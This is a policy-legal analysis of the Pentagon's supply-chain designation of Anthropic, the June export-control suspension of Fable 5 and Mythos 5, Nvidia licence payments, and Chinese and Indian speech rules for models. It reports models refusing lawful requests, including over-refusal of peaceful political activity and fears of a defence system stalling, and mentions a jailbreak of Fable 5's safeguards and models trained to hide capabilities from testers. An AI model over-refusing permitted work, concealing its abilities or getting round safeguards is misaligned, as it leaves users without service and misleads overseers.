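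Lin's most serious finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that this criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government could still win by proving it would have done the same anyway. Lin found no official who had described Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company and did not really fear sabotage.

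The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence, and that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. Michael's memo partly supports this argument. He listed four developments that raised the risk, and the first two were Anthropic's terms of service and an "approval role" that he claimed the company wanted in military decisions. Trump's post is ambiguous. He accused Anthropic of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon, which Lin read as a complaint about public pressure, but the rest of the sentence was about forcing the military to obey the company's terms. The record is good evidence that the criticism played a part, but it is less clear that it was decisive.

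But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not argued the point fully enough. She also left the Pentagon free to cancel its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious about interfering. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

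Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. Anthropic had argued that the whole definition implies bad intent, because "manipulate" appears beside words like "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority disagreed and read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, which a supplier can do to its own product for good reasons. On this reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function, not why.

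The majority considered whether the Pentagon had good reason to worry, pointing to government users whose requests Claude had refused and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's conclusion that the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

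Lin had described incidents of both kinds but treated them as less serious. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about the use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

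The two courts also focused on different stages of a model's development and use. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot enforce its terms once the Pentagon has installed a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model beforehand and could in theory supply updates. Both points can be true, since testing should catch many unwanted refusals but cannot cover every situation a war might produce. Anthropic differed from other companies in its willingness to impose limits. Their models cannot be fully tested either, and in California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other black-box AI systems.

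The 2018 Act normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before a designation, but Hegseth declared the matter urgent and acted at once. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the majority found that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure but called this harmless error, meaning that it made no difference to the result. Lin had rejected a similar argument about section 3252 because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed. Courts have good reason to ignore trivial mistakes, but this reasoning protects suppliers least when they most need a hearing, because the more determined an official is, the easier it is to argue that a hearing would have changed nothing.

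On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that Anthropic's public advocacy played no part in the decision. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's complaint about the press. The ruling would have been easier to defend if the majority had held that the Pentagon would have made the same decision because of the refusal alone.

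Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called Hegseth's decision "spectacular overreach" during the hearing, dissented. She argued that Congress passed the 2018 Act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

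### Would cancelling the contract have been enough?

The government has a strong argument for not relying on Claude. A base under missile attack might use a system built on Claude to coordinate its defences, and the system might stall because the situation resembles something Anthropic trained it to refuse. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. No military would want to depend on such a call during an attack. The government can also argue that decisions about how to fight a war should rest with officials whom voters can remove, rather than with Amodei.

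Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that a claim of national security cannot end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

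Anthropic's best answer is that all of this is a reason to stop buying Claude, which the Pentagon was free to do. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move to another supplier, and Hegseth had told him there were plenty of others. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. Lawfare took a similar view in March, accepting that Claude raised real concerns about reliability but arguing that the designation went beyond the law. (Rozenshtein, who co-wrote that analysis, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

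The government replies that cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from products that other companies sell to the Pentagon. Lin noted that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem, and that an existing rule already stops contractors from giving a barred company most subcontracts above $45,000. However, that rule exempts off-the-shelf products, which could include the commercial version of Claude. Officials would also first have to bar Anthropic through a slower process that gives the supplier notice. The Pentagon could probably have written a ban on Claude into individual contracts instead, but it would have had to do this for thousands of them.

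The Pentagon's failure to wait for Anthropic's response is harder to explain. Pentagon officials declared an urgent threat while requiring the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. A military at war may need that time to replace a tool it does not trust, but the same period would have given Anthropic time to respond to a letter.

### What contractors can still do

Hegseth's post went much further than either designation. Under it, a company that sold boots to the army and used Claude to run its payroll would have had to choose between the two. The government conceded in California that no statute authorised such a ban.

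The announcements hurt Anthropic's business before Lin first blocked them on 26 March. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about working with it, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had lifted the restrictions.

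The surviving designation is narrower. Mondaq advises that a contractor need not remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer gives written directions. Once the order applies to a contract, the contractor may not supply or use Claude in performing that contract, but can generally keep using Claude for unrelated business. The boot company can probably keep its payroll system. It must make a "reasonable inquiry" before promising that no Anthropic product is involved in its military work, and it should be able to document the separation. Some companies may decide that dropping Claude altogether is cheaper than proving where they use it, and part of Hegseth's wider ban would then survive in practice.

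### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

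The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is hard to defend, because this was the first major ruling on whether a supplier's openly stated limits can make it a security risk. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided whether to do so.

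Lin's permanent injunction remains in force in California. Both sides had agreed to pause the government's appeal of her earlier temporary injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action there after the September decision.

### Was it repurposing?

Both laws are meant to protect government systems from tampering by suppliers and others. The Pentagon used them to exclude a company that had refused a contract term, and even the D.C. Circuit described that refusal as the reason. Whether this counts as repurposing depends on which of the government's actions you consider.

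Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic is the clearest case of misuse, because the government admits that he had no power to impose it. The only court to rule on the section 3252 designation found that it went beyond the statute. The use of section 4713 is lawful for now, so if it was repurposing, the problem is loose wording that Congress could tighten. Anyone who thinks Congress meant to cover any supplier whose product might refuse an order will see no repurposing.

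OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which is a reason to look more closely at the motive for the designation. But many people in the industry evidently saw the designation as a threat rather than an opportunity. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did several technology trade associations. The Pentagon itself may have gained the most, since other AI suppliers now know what can happen to a company that refuses its demands.

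The courts protected Anthropic unevenly. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her within four weeks and struck most of them down after six months, which is quick for litigation, but the section 4713 designation has stayed in force throughout. Because the Pentagon chose to use two statutes, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and losing in either was enough to keep Claude out of military contracts.

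If the full court rehears the case and decides that "manipulate" does not cover openly stated safety limits, it can cancel the designation without ruling on whether the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech.

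## What has export licensing been used to obtain from AI and chip companies?

The Pentagon's designation kept Claude out of military contracts but left Anthropic free to sell it to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off public access to the company's two newest models for almost three weeks. The department relied on export control law, which the government had used a year earlier to bargain with the chipmaker Nvidia for a share of its sales to China.

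### Licences, deemed exports and private letters

American companies can export most things without a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require one for some goods, software and technology, depending on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments. It can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

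Showing controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, if a Canadian engineer works in Seattle on a temporary visa and her employer shows her the code, the law treats this as an export to Canada because she could take the knowledge home.

BIS normally adds a licence requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences, according to S&P Global (2026).

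BIS has good reason to be able to restrict sales by private letter, because Chinese buyers would stock up if it announced a new limit on chips months ahead. In August 2022 it wrote to Nvidia to stop sales of the company's best AI chips to China, and it published a general rule that October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes how such letters often precede public restrictions.

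### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

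At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer that night.

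David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and the co-chair of his council of science advisers, gave the government's fullest public account. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had imposed the control "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks considered the flaw grave because the safeguards separated a consumer product from Mythos's hacking abilities. He also said Anthropic had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and he denied that the control was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

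Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said that rival models could find the same software weaknesses without any bypass, and that no tester had found a general way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that withdrawing every model with a flaw like this would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

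Officials may also have worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a suspicion the news site Semafor reported. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this when the two discussed the flaw in Fable 5.

On 26 June Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

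By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that the filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also tested eight other models, including two from OpenAI and several of its own weaker ones, and found that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other security researchers could repeat them.

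### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to tell it about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list was more specific. The company promised government testers expanded early access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work beside them, and a "significant" allocation of computing power for government testing and research.

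It is hard to know how much of this the government won by imposing the controls. Anthropic had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and it described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The public commitments all concern security, and none gives the Pentagon what it had wanted on surveillance or autonomous weapons. This is evidence against the theory that the order was meant to reopen that dispute, but Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed.

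Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He set no criteria for this decision and promised no hearing or appeal. Such terms give a company a reason to agree to later requests, even ones it could lawfully refuse.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a BIS regulation allows letters about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for the second ground, but calls a requirement covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

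Both grounds require an export. If a student in Toronto types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, it is unclear whether Anthropic has exported anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government had a plausible legal framework, but that the framework's strength depended on which of three things the government was trying to control.

The model's weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. However, the weights stay on the servers that run the model, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but not the student. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

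The government could instead try to control the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might qualify, and the student would certainly have received it. An ordinary answer, such as a recipe, would not qualify. To justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That argument depends on the disputed facts about the flaw.

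The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access alone counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The essay also points out that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, not particular answers, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to make.

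The government's best reply may be to point to "distillation", in which a rival lab asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough access lets someone copy a model's abilities, the distinction between using the model and receiving it becomes less clear. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export.

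BIS's own record also makes its position harder to defend. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring some remote access under export control. This suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

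In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) makes a broader case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and exist to govern things with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. This is a fair account of the law's purpose, but it does not show that the student in Toronto received an export.

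Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. Anthropic could hardly have risked relying on that view, because breaking export law can be a crime.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after the government withdrew the controls. The judge never ruled on the merits, so BIS can use the same legal theory again.

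The 2018 Act also makes most BIS decisions harder to challenge in court, because it exempts them from the general statute under which people sue federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it would find it much harder to win by showing that a decision was careless or poorly explained.

### A safety measure or a punishment?

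If the government's account is right, the Fable 5 order was an improvised safety measure. Officials feared that the model would help attackers and, having no statute for withdrawing it, used the nearest one available. Export control is meant to keep foreign adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities, so the order would not be repurposing, even if it was unlawful.

Export control law was still poorly suited to the problem because it restricts foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in France could not. The government also restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, although Amazon's report concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. The suspected Chinese access might explain the Mythos 5 restriction, but Anthropic says officials never raised it in their talks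 about the flaw.

The strongest reason to suspect another motive is that the government did not restrict other models. Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to restrict even those with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to get rid of Anthropic. He did not issue the order, but his reaction makes it harder to rule out that some officials were pleased to see the company suffer.

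Sacks and Anthropic were partly comparing different things. Anthropic compared what the researchers had obtained from Fable 5 with what other models would produce, and on that measure its rivals were no safer. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, a comparison of what an attacker might obtain if the safeguards failed completely. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model, so officials had a legitimate reason to treat a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards more seriously than one in a weaker model's.

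It is less clear that the hole was large enough to justify an immediate shutdown. Kessler told Congress that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), makes such assessments. But the government demanded that Anthropic take the models down less than a day after Amazon's warning, and it has not published an evaluation. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, it is hard to explain why the government treated the hole as an emergency.

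The evidence fits a rushed security decision better than a planned punishment. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, the order came within a day of Amazon's warning, and Lutnick lifted it after the company made changes. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials less patient. The government could have avoided much of the suspicion by explaining the threat to the company and publishing a test that applied to everyone.

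Amodei had written days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic was therefore objecting to how officials used the power and to the lack of a fair process, not to the idea of a government stopping a release.

### Review before release

The government treated OpenAI differently. Before the limited launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government what the models could do and told officials which partners would receive them. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article, calls this a government-mandated preview, but OpenAI spoke only of a request, and no order to the company is public. The request at least shows that the government wanted to control OpenAI's releases as well as Anthropic's.

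The June executive order made review voluntary, but an official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. When Kessler was asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order.

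That remark is the best evidence so far that the review is voluntary mainly in name. A developer may decline to submit a model, but it now knows that BIS might respond with a letter like the one Anthropic received. It would then have to take the model offline before arguing about the law. Because developers know this, BIS can pressure them to submit models without sending many letters.

Developers have little published guidance on how to avoid one. The detailed AI review framework remained unpublished, although some companies had seen it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that groups on the left and right wanted the government to publish the document. There is good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a developer could train a model to hide what it can do, but that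 reason doesn't apply to the deadlines or the rules on which companies must take part.

Secrecy also leaves other governments unsure what the framework allows. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Conner was still asking in October whether the framework would prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the federal scheme was still officially voluntary in late November, and the bills that would require evaluations had not become law.

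### Nvidia's price for a licence

The US government has used chip export licences to obtain money. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits, would require a licence. By July officials had decided to allow the sales. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down to 15%. AMD, a smaller chipmaker, accepted a similar deal. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation setting out the arrangement.

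That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the United States received 25%. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, a more conventional way to collect the money, and BIS required chips bound for China to undergo testing in the United States first. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so the government could charge the tariff when the chips arrived for testing.

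The original 15% deal faced two serious legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court used that ban to strike down a harbour charge on exporters. The 2018 Act also prohibits fees for processing or considering a licence application. The government could answer that Nvidia had agreed to pay, so the money was neither a tax nor a fee, but this is weak because Nvidia could not legally make the sale without the government's permission.

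The tariff is easier to defend because it falls on imports and uses a different law from the one the Supreme Court considered in February. A challenger could still argue that it is an export tax in practice, since the chips enter the country only on their way to China. But Nvidia wanted the licences, so it had little reason to sue, and almost anyone else would struggle to show that the payments had harmed them.

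Officials did defend the sales on security grounds, arguing that Chinese developers who depend on American chips have less reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers and help them catch up. Trump also called the H20 obsolete. Critics answer that China is short of computing power and that even an older chip would help its military. The two sides do disagree about security, but the case for the sales also reflects an industrial policy of keeping American chipmakers dominant.

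Neither side's argument explains the payment. Giving the US Treasury 15% of the price does not make Nvidia's chips less useful to the Chinese army. The government should have refused the licence if the H20 was too dangerous to sell, and granted it without payment otherwise. Using the licence to raise revenue is a much clearer case of repurposing than the Fable 5 order.

*Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026), published while Fable 5 was offline, featured a complaint that Canadians could not use American models while the chips that make them could still reach China. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of both parties pushed for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Stricter controls could keep more chips out of China, but they would also make more sales depend on a licence. Unless Congress bans payments for licences more clearly than it did in 2018, a president would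 have more opportunities to ask for such payments.

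## How have safety rules been used to control what AI models say?

The order that took Fable 5 offline restricted who could use the model, regardless of what it said. China's government directly regulates chatbots' answers, using the same test that checks for discrimination, privacy violations and other ordinary hazards. India briefly tried to require permission for some models soon after a chatbot gave an unflattering answer about the country's prime minister. American officials have relied on purchasing rules and letters to companies, which free-speech law treats very differently from conditions on releasing a model.

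### China's question banks

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. Officially this is a filing, but Pan and Xu describe it as government approval in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute.

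In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this document set the standard for the Article 17 assessment. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect in November 2025.

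Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight come under socialist core values. The first of these is incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and the group also includes terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, leaks of personal information and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. To test for these risks, a company builds three banks of questions.

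| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5% |

The general bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other risks. The company should update all three banks every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates every week.

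The third bank, of questions the model should answer, includes ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't train its model to avoid politics altogether. The model has to discuss these subjects without saying anything that a grader would mark as harming the national image, which pushes it towards an approved account of them.

The 2025 standard is formally only a recommendation, and its question banks and refusal pass marks are in a reference appendix. Companies still have good reason to follow it, because they need an assessment to file. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that the regulator's teams focused strongly on politically sensitive questions when they audited models.

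The 2024 version also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons. None of the 31 risks names these dangers, so a company could pass without testing for them, while political content has a minimum number of questions. (Chinese authorities have since addressed catastrophic risks in a separate, non-binding framework.)

This is not repurposing, because Article 4 states the political aim openly. Georgetown University's translators also note that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and a Chinese official could argue that political stability has always been part of *anquan*. The system matters to other countries because a regulator that has question banks, pass marks and the power to delay a launch can add a political topic by writing another fifty questions.

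### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each one 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10% to 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the other five. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

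The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, was also the only one from before the 2023 measures took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu make no causal claim, and newer results suggest another explanation. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts and 50 factual claims critical of China, for example that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the uncontroversial requests but only 18% of the critical ones, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied with 88% and 24%. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 complied with 99% and 92%, a smaller drop than for several American models. Z.ai also made ChatGLM, so ChatGLM's low refusal rate may reflect the company's choices as well as the date.

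Part of Kimi's result came from a separate filter that Moonshot runs alongside the model, which blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China. Someone who downloads a model and runs it elsewhere avoids this kind of filter, but not restrictions the developer has trained into the model.

In a September preprint, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government between versions of each request. When the requests were in English, Chinese models refused 86% of those set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in China to official channels.

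The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests for simple criticism of a government, although most of them correctly distinguished criticism from organising when asked. A developer may think it safer for a model to refuse too much than to risk an answer that upsets the regulator.

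Liu and colleagues also give reasons for caution. American models refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad, so Chinese regulation cannot be the only cause of such differences. The Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse political requests, compared with other harmful ones, was 18 percentage points greater than the American models', but with only eight models a difference that large could easily be chance. When requests were written in Chinese, the gap in refusals between those set in China and those set abroad was much smaller, partly because the models often gave evasive answers instead of refusing.

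American developers may be spreading foreign speech restrictions without being legally required to. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and cited Thai law, although the researchers were in Australia. The Board could not determine the cause, and warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. The pattern could come from training data or from a company's general caution about endangering protesters.

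### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way, but it gave a more guarded answer about Donald Trump. India's junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the answer about Modi violated the country's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code.

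On 1 March, with a general election due to begin in April, his ministry sent platforms an advisory. It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. They also had to label such models as fallible, make sure their systems did not threaten the integrity of elections, and report back within 15 days.

Entrepreneurs and investors objected, and within days Chandrasekhar said that the rule was meant for large platforms rather than start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that still required labels but not permission. It had never been clear that the ministry had the legal power to demand permission.

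The government had a safety argument. Google conceded that Gemini could be unreliable on current events, and warning users about that is sensible. But the ministry asked for far more than a warning label, a week after a minister had complained about a political answer. The timing makes it likely that the answer influenced the rule.

The rule's effect on what models said is harder to establish. On 12 March Google announced that Gemini would not answer questions about India's election. It had announced similar limits for the American election the previous December, so it might have done this without the rule. No company is known to have been refused permission before the rule was dropped.

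### Was earlier safety policy ideological?

American conservatives argue, with some evidence, that AI safety policy was already ideological before Trump returned to office. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their most powerful models and also contained a section on equity and civil rights. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to generative AI that listed twelve risks, including environmental damage, harmful bias and threats to "information integrity" alongside help with chemical and biological weapons.

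A voter could reasonably want the government to test whether models help people make nerve agents without wanting it to decide what counts as misinformation. Officials can usually agree on whether a recipe for a nerve agent works, but identifying misinformation often requires a political judgement, which can change. In May 2021, Facebook stopped removing posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, as the question of the virus's origin became more open.

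Defenders of the earlier policy reasonably reply that checking whether an AI system discriminates against job applicants helps enforce existing law, since Congress has already prohibited discrimination in hiring and lending. NIST's guide was also voluntary, and no developer had to meet a pass mark before releasing a model.

The best-known example of a "woke" model does not show government control either. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black Vikings and of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not accounted for cases where this made no sense. The political climate may have encouraged that choice, but no federal rule required it. Conservatives have a strong case that the official lists of risks were too broad, but a much weaker one that officials dictated answers.

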